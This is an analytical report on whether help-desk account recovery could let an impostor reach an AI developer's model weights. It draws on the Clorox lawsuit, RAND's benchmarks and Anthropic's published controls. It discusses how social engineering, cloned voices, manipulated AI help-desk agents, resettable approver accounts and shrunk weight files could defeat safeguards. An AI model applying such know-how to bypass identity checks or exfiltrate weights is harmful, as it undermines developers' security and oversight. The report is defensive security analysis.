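The most detailed account of a staff help desk failing comes from one side of a lawsuit. In July 2025, the household-products maker Clorox sued its former IT contractor Cognizant in a California state court over a cyberattack in August 2023. Cognizant had run Clorox's employee service desk, including password and second-factor support, from 2013 to 2023. *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, in Today's General Counsel, describes the two rules in dispute. Agents had to confirm a caller's identity through Clorox's own verification system and notify the relevant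 people after any reset.

Clorox alleges that the agents ignored both. According to the complaint, they gave an impostor passwords and reset second factors without verifying who was calling. They allegedly did this more than once on the same day for the same employee, and no one questioned the pattern. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls.

In February 2023, months before the attack, Clorox's service-desk manager asked Cognizant to implement an updated reset procedure, according to CISO2CISO's account of the complaint. After some chasing, Cognizant's team lead confirmed that this had been done and that the team had been educated, which Clorox now calls a lie.

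Cognizant rejects the blame, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow scope of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed" (Reuters, in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). Clorox is seeking $380 million. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported on 25 March that a judge had dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists the other claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence. Letting these claims proceed means that they are legally adequate, but it does not establish that Clorox's account of the facts is true.

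If the facts are roughly right, the process failed even though the policy was sound. An auditor would not have found the problem by reading the policy, and would have received a reassuring answer if they had asked the contractor about training. The reset tools apparently let an agent proceed without completing an identity check, the same fault that Lee and colleagues inferred at the two smaller phone carriers.

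The case also weakens the argument that an AI developer, unlike a phone carrier, bears the loss from its own errors. If a contractor runs the help desk, the agents who decide which callers to believe work for a firm that earns a modest fee for each desk and loses nothing immediately if it makes a mistake. Clorox is trying to shift its loss onto its contractor, but at the time of the ruling, nearly three years after the attack, it was not certain to succeed. A developer could not expect damages to make up for its loss, because they would not retrieve a copied file.

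These cases suggest that neither money nor general competence protects a help desk. They are weaker evidence of what an intruder could reach inside an AI developer with a reset account, because much of the damage at MGM, Marks and Spencer and Clorox came from disruption, and an intruder can disrupt a business without reaching its best-guarded secret.

### RAND's estimates for model weights

RAND's 2024 report comes closest to linking those companies to model weights. RAND listed 38 methods an attacker might use to make progress towards stealing weights, and asked experts how likely each was to work for each of five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. Three of the 38 methods are relevant to help desks.

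| Method | OC1: amateurs | OC2: opportunistic professionals | OC3: syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Alternative, less secure authentication or access schemes | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) |
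| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |

The first row's score of 3 for amateurs looks alarming, but it does not mean that an amateur has an even chance of stealing a frontier model.

RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only the security that practically everyone has, equivalent to SL1. Such a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not necessarily a phishing-resistant kind, and RAND introduces hardware keys for sensitive interactions with the weights only at SL2. Most frontier developers would presumably object that they are past SL1. The scores don't show how much lower the first row would be for a company at SL3.

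An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several more steps remain. Access to an employee's account counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but access to a random company device with no useful permissions does not. The rows therefore describe progress towards a theft, and multiplying them would not give the probability of one. RAND asked the experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier steps that a method requires, so some of the same difficulties affect more than one row.

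The figures are also judgements. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the result as a rough centre of opinion. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it. Opinions varied relatively little on the digital methods, which include all three rows here. RAND is less clear about whose chances it estimated. In a note under the scores, it refers to an arbitrary actor from each class, but in the accompanying explanation it says that each score represents the most capable actor in the class. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both syndicates and insiders.

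Each score also refers to a single operation. A method in the middle of the lowest band has a 10% chance of success. If *n* attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh attempt. Independence is a strong assumption when all seven target the same help desk, because they will face the same rules and perhaps the same agents. It is more reasonable when they target seven different companies. A low score therefore offers some reassurance to a single developer, but less to anyone who wants no developer's weights to be stolen.

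### Why lost-key recovery scores lower

RAND's category "alternative authentication or access schemes" explicitly includes the procedure for users who have forgotten a password or lost a security key. That row starts at 1 and reaches only 4 for the most capable states. This seems at first to contradict the corporate record.

Part of the explanation is that tricking a help-desk agent into resetting the wrong account fits RAND's definition of social engineering, which is influencing employees to do things that allow an attack. RAND discusses Lapsus$ under that heading. Its examples of alternative schemes are an old email interface with weaker login rules, internet-connected devices with trivial passwords, and administrative consoles that hundreds of organisations had left open without any password. None of these required deceiving a person. The experts who scored the row may have been thinking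 mostly about forgotten technical entry points.

The scoring method also lowers the score. Each score combines the chance that the weakness exists at the target, the chance that the attacker can exploit it and the attacker's willingness to try. RAND sees no inherent reason for an alternative login path to be weaker than the main one, but says companies often neglect it. It adds that finding a weak path takes systematic, time-consuming work, but exploiting it should then be fairly easy. An amateur with several days to spare would often give up before finding one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of companies have a serious flaw of this kind and that an amateur finds it in a third of those cases. Even if exploiting it always works, the overall chance is 10%, which is a score of 1. The same score could result from a rare flaw that is easy to find or a common one that is hard to find.

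Help-desk recovery is not very well hidden, since employees need to know how to ask for it. In the SIM-swap study, callers with no special skill usually succeeded. Those calls concerned customer accounts and brought nobody closer to a guarded file, so they do not refute RAND's low score, but they do suggest that the score would be a poor guide to how a particular help desk would respond to a particular caller. The first row is probably more relevant to that question, although it also covers mass phishing emails and is therefore too broad to serve as a help-desk success rate.

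The balance between the two rows should also shift as a company improves its logins. Phishing-resistant keys defeat many of the attacks behind the high scores for social engineering but don't change the recovery process. A developer that has given everyone security keys has probably reduced its overall risk and increased recovery's share of what remains. This is a good reason to audit recovery at companies with strong authentication, where the security team may think it has solved the problem.

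### Break-glass access

The accounts most valuable to a thief do not always belong to the people who build models. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, certain people may have "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. RAND's examples include people in IT operations, the legal department and law enforcement. This access can extend to all the relevant encryption keys.

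RAND says it is particularly concerned about break-glass access because it bypasses many of the defences that protect everyone else's access and often leads to sensitive material that is hard to reach any other way. Some of the departments that hold this access are also not technically minded, which makes their staff easier to attack. RAND does not score break-glass access separately. It discusses the subject at the end of its section on compromised credentials, next to the methods intruders use to turn a small foothold into a larger one. Its scores for those methods reach 5 from OC3 upwards.

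The alternative schemes include a second kind of exception. Many software teams that require two people to approve a sensitive change also have a way to skip the second approval when something urgent breaks. RAND discusses this in the same passage as lost-key recovery, and the two are similar in that the company has a strict rule, a legitimate reason to suspend it, and a person who decides whether that reason applies.

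The usual ranking of accounts by job title can therefore mislead a help desk. Agents might check a senior researcher who asks for a new key more carefully than a lawyer, even if the lawyer's account can unlock more in an emergency. The NCSC's advice to give special attention to staff with elevated privileges is sensible, but it depends on the company having an accurate list of them. Agents at an outside contractor are unlikely to know which accounts carry rare emergency powers unless the reset software flags them.

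An auditor limited to what an ordinary user can do would have trouble finding this problem. An outsider cannot see who holds break-glass access and could not responsibly impersonate that person to test it. AI companies may share the ordinary help-desk weakness, but this kind of audit may be less able to reveal it than proponents of this view think.

### Cloned voices and automated agents

RAND marked the social-engineering scores with an asterisk to show that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. In 2024 it suspected that personalised phishing would be among the first attacks to benefit from AI, because language models were already automating it. AI-generated voices are a more obvious concern than phishing for a telephone help desk.

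Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played real and cloned voices to listeners, who judged a clone to be the same person as its original about 80% of the time and correctly recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners heard short recordings, had no conversation with the speaker and were not trained to be suspicious, so the percentages would not transfer directly to a help desk. Criminals have begun using the technique, and in May 2025 the FBI warned the public that impostors had been sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials.

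Voice cloning undermines one of the better arguments that a staff help desk is safer than a phone carrier's, which is that colleagues know the caller's voice and can vouch for her. If the clone is good, that familiarity becomes a liability because it makes the colleague confident in a mistaken identification. NIST's ban on voice biometrics cannot stop a person from trusting a voice they recognise.

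Most of the known losses owe little to voice cloning. In an article about the Clorox case carried by CISO2CISO, Prabhjyot Kaur of the research firm Everest Group said that attackers turn to cloned voices or deepfakes "only if simple tricks fail". If Clorox's account is accurate, its attacker did not need a cloned voice because the help-desk agents did not check who was calling. Better voice imitation would matter most at desks that do check callers but rely partly on recognising people. A company could remove that reliance by requiring evidence of identity that does not depend on the caller's voice.

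An AI system replacing the human agent would not get tired or flustered at the end of a shift, and a company could update it everywhere at once. But if it could reset accounts, the requester's words would go straight to the system making the decision. RAND gives scores of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 to a related attack, in which someone words a request so that an AI model runs code it should not. In one of its examples, a user manipulated a mathematics application built on GPT-3 into exposing private settings. That case did not involve a login reset, and models have improved a great deal since, but the design lesson still applies. The identity check should sit in ordinary software outside the model, so that no wording of a request can bypass it.

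Automation would also make audits faster. Showing that a help desk very rarely accepts an impostor requires hundreds of attempts, which would take a human caller weeks. A company could test its own AI help-desk agent that many times in an afternoon, but an attacker could make as many attempts just as quickly unless the company limits them.

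## The view that access to weights differs from ordinary company IT

An impostor who gets an employee's login reset gains access to everything that employee's account can reach. At a casino or a retailer, that was enough to disrupt the whole business. At an AI developer, the impostor might be able to read email and bring down a website but still be far from obtaining the weights, because a well-designed system lets no single account copy them. People who hold this view can accept that AI companies' help desks are as fallible as any others and still expect an audit of those desks to reveal little about weight theft.

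RAND provides most of the material for this argument but does not make it. Its benchmark for each security level lists the minimum measures experts thought a system would need, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below. Among developers' publications, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) comes closest to making the argument. It says that requiring a second person's approval makes "a compromise of any one user account less likely" to expose the weights. How much less likely depends on which measures a company has adopted, so it helps to follow one stolen identity through RAND's levels.

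### A hardware key for every sensitive action

At SL2, the weights are kept on servers, never on laptops. To read the weights, or change code that can read them, a person needs a FIDO security key and a connection through the company's internal network. RAND wants users to present the key for each sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than a minute or so after the last check. The system records all of these actions.

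Repeated requests for a key stop an intruder who has only a stolen password, and they limit one who has taken over a logged-in session to about a minute. An impostor with a reset account can pass every check, because the help desk has enrolled a key for them. SL2 also allows access for the model's whole development team. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model at this level but calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. An impostor using the account of an engineer on that team could therefore still reach the weights directly at SL2, so the argument that access to weights really differs from ordinary company IT has to begin at SL3.

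### Few people and narrow interfaces

At SL3, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. They work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests several designs.

The narrowest kind of access is through a set of functions that the security team has certified. An ordinary user sends text and gets text back. A trusted researcher can also fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose) by passing numbers into and out of its outer layers, without seeing the weights in between. Certification has to be strict, because someone could eventually copy the whole model through a function that returned even one weight at a time.

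A looser design lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave it. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND suggests a room with an isolated network, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot bring storage devices in or out. Someone who takes over an account by impersonating its owner on the phone gains very little if the account works only inside such a room, because they would have to go there in person.

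RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access. No more than 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work in the isolated room and 20 may make copies of the weights. Nobody keeps access permanently. Each full copy (for a new data centre, for example) needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

In a company of 3,000 people (an invented figure), the 20 who can copy the weights are fewer than one in a hundred. Impostors presumably don't pick employees at random, so that small share is limited protection. A short list helps more by making stricter rules practical. The company could require those 20 people to appear in person to replace a lost key, which would be impractical for all 3,000.

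SL3 adds multiparty authorisation, under which at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass this, whether through a "force submit" feature or by editing the files by other means. Sensitive actions must also wait, possibly for a long time, until security staff review them. The wait helps against a mistaken reset because it gives the real employee time to notice that her old key has stopped working.

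Perhaps the most demanding requirement is for independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If a company treats its whole login system as one layer, an impostor with a perfectly forged identity should still face another barrier that does not depend on identity.

### How long one account would need

A limit on output is a barrier of that kind. In RAND's example, each approved researcher may take 1 GB of output a month. To move a model of 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, through one account would take

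1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per month = 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

However, a thief does not need the whole file. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, the thief could take a quarter of the data, because models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. Many large models are also divided into "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the work, and RAND suggests that a fraction of the weights, such as 25%, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Combining these two reductions would leave a sixteenth of the original data. RAND expects people to find more ways to reduce the size, and advises companies to assume that the "effective" size is at most a tenth of the size in storage, and preferably less.

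| Data the thief needs | One account at 1 GB a month | Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (the whole file) | 83 years | 20 months |
| 100 GB (a tenth) | 8 years and 4 months | 2 months |

Even eight years is far longer than an impostor could expect to keep someone else's account. If the owner took a month to notice, the impostor would have 1 GB, or 1% of the effective size. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights is of much use, though it warns that this judgement may change.

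The table's last column uses RAND's suggestion that a company might give quotas to 50 accounts. An attacker probably couldn't get 50 employees' logins reset without being noticed, but one intruder deep inside the network might control many accounts at once, and two months is not very long. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. A single researcher who used the full monthly quota would take 12 GB a year, so RAND's example quota and limit are inconsistent for a model of that size. A company that copied the quota without the overall limit would be much less safe than the 83-year figure implies.

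The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. The limits also depend on the weights file being huge, and RAND says they might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, points out that training know-how can fit into a few lines of code. Output limits therefore offer it little protection, and an impostor who reached the right document could steal it on the first day.

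### Isolation and hardware

The output limit at SL3 covers only some of the ways to reach the weights. At SL4 it covers every continuous connection between the weights and the outside world, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. The limit therefore applies even to an impostor using the most senior login in the company.

RAND's example limit for SL4 is a total of 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years. If the company calculated the 5% from the file's size in storage but a thief needed only a tenth of that amount, the theft would take two years, so it matters that companies base the limit on the smaller effective size. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

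The weights also sit on dedicated machines, behind simple, specialised hardware that accepts only requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that a further measure, confidential computing, is valuable. It handles data in a protected area of the processor and keeps it encrypted everywhere else. In RAND's version, the protected area generates the decryption key and never releases it. Only code that the company has already audited and signed can run there, and this code outputs the model's answers but never the weights.

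When confidential computing keeps the decryption key from employees, they cannot lose it and a help desk cannot give it to the wrong person. Someone must still decide which code to sign, so the people who approve code become more important. In 2024, RAND described the technology as not yet ready for production on the graphics processors that run AI models, and said it did not protect them against physical attack.

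SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights. RAND explains that an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could otherwise propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives other people a chance to see the change and stop it.

### A key that nobody can replace

SL5 allows no recovery. Under what RAND calls an irrecoverable key policy, there are "no alternative access or key retrieval systems" for any key used to encrypt or access the weights. If someone loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever".

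NIST's guidelines allow recovery even for accounts at the highest login level. RAND's policy would prohibit recovery of weight keys, along with any break-glass access that depends on retrieving a key. A company that followed RAND's policy strictly would have no help-desk process for recovering weight keys that an auditor could test.

The policy leaves a practical problem unsolved. A company needs some way to give new employees access. If an existing employee who loses her key can go through that process again as though she were new, the company still has a recovery process. That process may be very good, with an in-person interview and several approvers, but its security would depend on how well people check identity. To avoid this, the company would have to bar her from the weights permanently or design the system so that no individual's key mattered very much.

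The policy could also make a valuable model permanently inaccessible. Suppose only one key can unlock a model that cost $200 million to train, and its holder has a 2% chance of losing that key in a given year. The expected loss is $4 million a year. If the company kept three copies under separate keys, with independent chances of loss, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be about eight in a million. The 2% is invented, but the example shows that spare copies can make the risk of losing the model manageable. However, the company must guard each spare, and a researcher who loses her own key still cannot get back to work.

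At SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND says security should come first at SL5, even when a system is down and breaking a rule would be the quickest way to repair it. A business that serves paying customers around the clock would find that hard to accept.

RAND proposes a more radical solution for models in everyday use, based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. RAND's version would hold the model's weights. It could run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights, so no employee or group of employees could obtain a copy, whatever their logins allowed. Such a device would be the strongest support for the view that access to weights differs from ordinary company IT, but RAND knew of none in 2024.

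### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published enough about its measures to compare them with the benchmarks, which describe what companies should do. In May 2025 it activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale, not RAND's. These included more than 100 new security controls.

Two-party control is the most important of these against a stolen identity. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also set limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary and somewhat experimental. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise got deep into its systems.

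*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document, gives a later list of ten controls, including two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, hardware keys and monitoring for unusual activity. Users with privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour. An impostor who has obtained a working key from the help desk can pass that check, but may have more trouble with two other controls, under which the company authorises individual devices and rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. A new key alone does not satisfy these two controls, but they lose much of their value if the same help desk can also approve a replacement laptop.

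*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts the caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six. Secrecy about weak points is reasonable, but it means an outsider cannot tell whether two-party approval covers every route to the weights or only most of them. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. RAND warns that a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere can undo otherwise comprehensive protection, so a single exception could matter more than the number of controls.

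The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes states that target the company specifically, insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced, and "sophisticated" insiders. Until May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) first released in September 2023, explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The policy's revision history shows that Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. In August 2026, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques, and said no frontier developer could stop them.

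Anthropic uses "sophisticated" in an unusual sense, for any insider who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. An employee of ordinary technical skill would qualify if her job allowed her to make the request. The most important case for this report is a criminal who takes over her account through account recovery. He would have much the same access as an insider whom the standard excludes, but he would also belong to a group that it covers, because the standard classifies insiders by their access and outsiders by who they are. The published text does not make clear how much protection the company claims in this case.

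### Plans, and progress towards SL5

Anthropic announced other measures only as plans. In October 2024, it said it intended to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, which is close to RAND's requirement at SL3. It called these descriptions non-binding. Neither its May 2025 account nor the ten controls of August 2026 include such tools by name. The 2025 account is not a complete list, so the company may have built them, but outsiders have no published evidence that it did.

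The plans since then are more ambitious. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former safety targets, describes a small prototype to show how the company's main work would look under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks, and how much productivity it would lose. In February 2026, the company also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but in April it chose two other projects.

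By May, after early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to measure the cost. It had given less attention to the physical security they would need. It had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, and planned to move systems that run models for users into isolated environments "in the near future". A wider programme to harden its internal systems against weight theft and other attacks has a target date of July 2027.

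Running a finished model is probably the easiest work to isolate, because it needs only text in and text out. Research is harder to isolate, and it gives more employees a reason to handle the weights directly. Successfully isolating deployment first would therefore not necessarily remove the accounts an impostor would most want.

One company's account does not show what the whole industry does. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, roughly estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. She also said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 prohibits. These were personal impressions, and companies may have improved considerably in the year and a half since.

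Thiergart's task force of about 40 people from across the industry produced the draft SL5 standard. The open questions she listed in 2025 included whether a company could continue to run models for users at all under SL5. She also argued that the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The industry is still working out how to operate under most of the measures that would make a stolen identity nearly useless.

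### Researchers who can read the weights

RAND's section on interfaces also challenges the case for a difference, noting that many existing ways of working satisfy none of its three designs because they give full access to the weights. Its examples include popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works by examining its internal activity. Where researchers still use such tools without further restrictions, one person's account can reach the whole file, and the 83-year calculation does not apply.

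The number of these people matters a great deal. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, imagines a chief executive who gives 50 employees full read access and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves an almost two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident.

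His example concerns employees who steal, but a similar calculation applies to employees whom someone else impersonates. If each account has a 2% chance of being taken over by an impostor in some period, and the chances are independent, the risk of at least one takeover is about 33% for 20 accounts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The real chances would not be independent, because the accounts share a help desk, and how well it works might affect the safety of them all. The company would therefore benefit from checking that desk before it gave anyone full access.

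RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts this number to the low tens, while others said that such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces make the dispute less important, since people who cannot read the weights do not count towards the total in the same way. This argument is persuasive for a company that has built such interfaces.

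### Approvers who lose their keys too

Two-party control depends on an honest person controlling the second account if an impostor has the first. But approvers also lose security keys and may use the same help desk to replace them.

Let *p* be the chance that an impostor gets one account reset. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting both accounts is *p*². With *p* at 10%, that is 1%, so the second approval cuts the risk of this attack tenfold. But if the desk applies the same bad rule to everyone, an impostor who succeeds once will almost certainly succeed again, and the chance stays close to 10%. The uniformly weak checks at the three largest phone carriers suggest that this concern is realistic.

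An honest approver may not stop the impostor either. The request comes from a colleague's account, with a valid key and a plausible reason. The approver can judge whether the reason makes sense, but may assume that the login system has established who is asking. In describing its two-party control, Anthropic mentions authentication, a justification and an authorisation, but does not say whether the second person checks the requester's identity in some other way.

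A company could close most of this gap by suspending an account's permission to request or approve weight access whenever the help desk restores that account, until a manager has met the employee in person. The inconvenience would be small, because the rule would affect a few dozen people who rarely lose their keys. Without such a safeguard, an approval rule is only partly independent of the help desk and should not count as a separate layer in RAND's sense.

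### Other companies' recovery processes

Developers often keep weights in data centres that belong to cloud providers, whose employees have their own accounts, keys and help desks. RAND says that at SL3 no third-party service should have access to the weights, and any supplier who could reach sensitive material should be as secure as the developer. It suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might.

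Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to models. Account recovery is not on the published list, so a partner could presumably meet the multi-factor requirement while replacing lost factors on weak evidence of identity. Anthropic's contract with a partner may well be more specific than the public summary.

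This problem is likely to grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. The company also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to misuse or imitate its models. Confidential computing would help, because a provider's administrator could not read weights that stay encrypted outside the processor. Without it, the security of a developer's weights depends partly on other firms' help desks, as the security of some Lapsus$ victims depended on their suppliers' support contractors.

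Access to weights differs from ordinary company IT because some controls keep working after a help desk makes a mistake, not because AI companies have better help desks. Output limits in hardware and keys that never leave a processor still protect the weights almost completely after a mistaken reset. Hardware keys for staff barely help at that point, and second approvals help only if the approver's account is harder to reset than the requester's. A developer at SL4 could reasonably treat a mistaken reset as a contained incident. A developer still between SL2 and SL3 would first need to know which accounts can read the full weights.

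| Question | Ordinary company IT | Weight access under RAND's benchmarks | What can remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a working login give? | Usually, everything the employee can open | Use of a restricted interface (SL3) | Research tools that read the full weights |
| Who else must agree? | Often nobody | At least two people for changes to sensitive code, and several for each full copy (SL3) | Approvers whose accounts the same help desk can reset |
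| How fast can data leave? | Often as fast as the network allows | A few per cent of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware (SL4) | Exceptions, or a less secure copy elsewhere |
| Can outside firms grant access? | Often, through contractors and suppliers | No third-party access to the weights (SL3) | Cloud providers with weak recovery processes |
| What happens to a lost key? | The help desk enrols a new one | Nobody can recover it (SL5) | A process for new keyholders that also readmits old ones |

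## The view that only a test with the company's consent can work

A researcher can phone a carrier about a number she pays for, but she has no staff account at an AI developer. She would have to pose as a locked-out employee to find out how the developer's help desk treats one. People who take the consent view say that she should not, and that only the company can authorise a realistic test. On this view, anyone who wants to know how well the company handles account recovery must persuade it to agree to a test.

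Security testers, bank regulators, RAND and a 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies each make part of the case for consent. But Narayanan and Lee argue that a test bought by a company serves the company.

### An account that belongs to someone else

In the published audits, the researchers mostly owned the accounts they asked to recover, so a careless agent only handed an account back to its owner. If the same call succeeded for a real employee's account, a stranger would hold a working key to an AI developer's systems. The help desk would probably also have disabled the employee's key, locking her out until someone fixed the mistake.

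Narayanan and Lee faced a milder version of this problem with banks, which they left out of their studies because they would have needed accounts there. They suggest crowd-sourcing, which would mean recruiting existing account holders. An AI developer's employees could volunteer in the same way, but they would risk their jobs, and they have no right to lend their accounts. A researcher who joined the company to test its help desk would have the same difficulty, since her contract would almost certainly require her to follow its security rules.

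An outsider can open a customer account with an AI developer and test how support staff restore it. This would be an ordinary security policy audit and might be useful to customers. It would reveal little about the security of the weights, because a customer account gives access only to the public service, and different staff may well handle employees' lost keys under different rules.

### What the law allows

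The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also forbids knowingly unauthorised access. A researcher who logged in with a key obtained by impersonating an employee would be hard to defend under either law. The employee's permission might not help, since normally the employer decides which outsiders may have access.

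She might avoid the access offence by ending the call as soon as the agent agreed to the reset. But she would still have used a false identity to make a company change its security settings. Laws on fraud and impersonation vary between countries and between US states, and often depend on whether the caller meant to gain something or cause a loss. A researcher with honest motives might have a good defence, but few universities would want to risk a court case.

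In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal Act. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it covers only research designed to avoid harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers and developers create further "safe harbors" for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. A safe harbour offered by a developer would amount to standing consent. Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, already work this way, but they commonly exclude attempts to deceive staff.

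### The people on the other end

A carrier with thousands of agents would struggle to identify which of them had failed a researcher's test. A staff help desk may have only a few agents and a record of every reset, so the company could identify the agent who failed even if the researchers recorded no names. If the company commissions the test, it can promise beforehand that no agent will be penalized for failing.

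A company that consents can also warn staff in general terms without revealing the date. In *(OUO)-Independent Evaluation of NRC's Potential Compromise of Systems (Social Engineering)*, the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended telling staff that they would face periodic tests. The inspector general also recommended guidance that mentions the consequences of breaking password rules, so a company's consent does not guarantee that staff will be treated leniently.

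Someone also has to tell the staff afterwards that the call was a test. Auditors at the US housing-finance regulator phoned 120 employees and contractors with a false security warning, to see whether they would report it to the help desk. The auditors spoke to five and left messages for the rest, and 45 of the 120 did not report the call, according to FEDweek. The agency later told its staff that the call had been part of an authorised test. An outsider could send the same message, but the staff would have no particular reason to believe it.

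Publication adds another risk, because details of an unfixed flaw would mainly help attackers, who would need only a telephone to use them. A phone carrier's customers can act on a warning, for instance by moving their login codes from text messages to an app, but the public can do nothing to protect a developer's weights. A researcher could wait to publish until the company said it had fixed the flaw, but from outside she could confirm this only by calling again.

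Government auditors commonly keep such findings secret. The "OUO" in the nuclear report's title stands for "official use only". According to the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *2-Year Summary of Security Controls in Selected State and Local Entities (2024-2025)* (2026), the state's auditors give each agency a confidential report because releasing it could jeopardise the agency's security. They periodically publish a summary covering several agencies.

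### Penetration tests and their success rates

A test with the company's consent can still surprise the help desk, because a few managers can approve it without telling the agents who answer the phone. If the contract puts social engineering in scope, the testers can pose as employees and see whether an agent will reset a login or enrol a new device.

In Kosinski's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, an undated article on IBM's website, Stephanie Carruthers, who leads such work at IBM, says her team had been "successful every single time" it tried to get a client's help desk to reset a password. This is the closest thing to a published success rate for consented tests of staff help desks, but the article does not give the number of tests. By the method used earlier for the phone carriers, the true rate could be as low as 69% if there were ten tests, or as low as 93% if there were fifty.

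The article also leaves unclear what counted as a success. A tester who can phone several agents needs only one of them to make a mistake. If each call had a 30% chance of working, a test of ten independent calls would succeed with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

Testers could therefore have a perfect record even against help desks that refuse most impostors. That would not reassure an AI developer, because an attacker can also call more than once. The figure is a poor estimate for help desks in general, because IBM sells these tests and its clients may differ from companies that never buy one. But it does show that some companies that paid for a test had a serious weakness.

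Carruthers recommends several independent proofs of identity, such as a manager who vouches for the caller and a one-time code sent to the employee's registered device. One client used a changing company code word, and her team got someone to reveal it. An audit of the written policy would probably have counted the code word as a strength.

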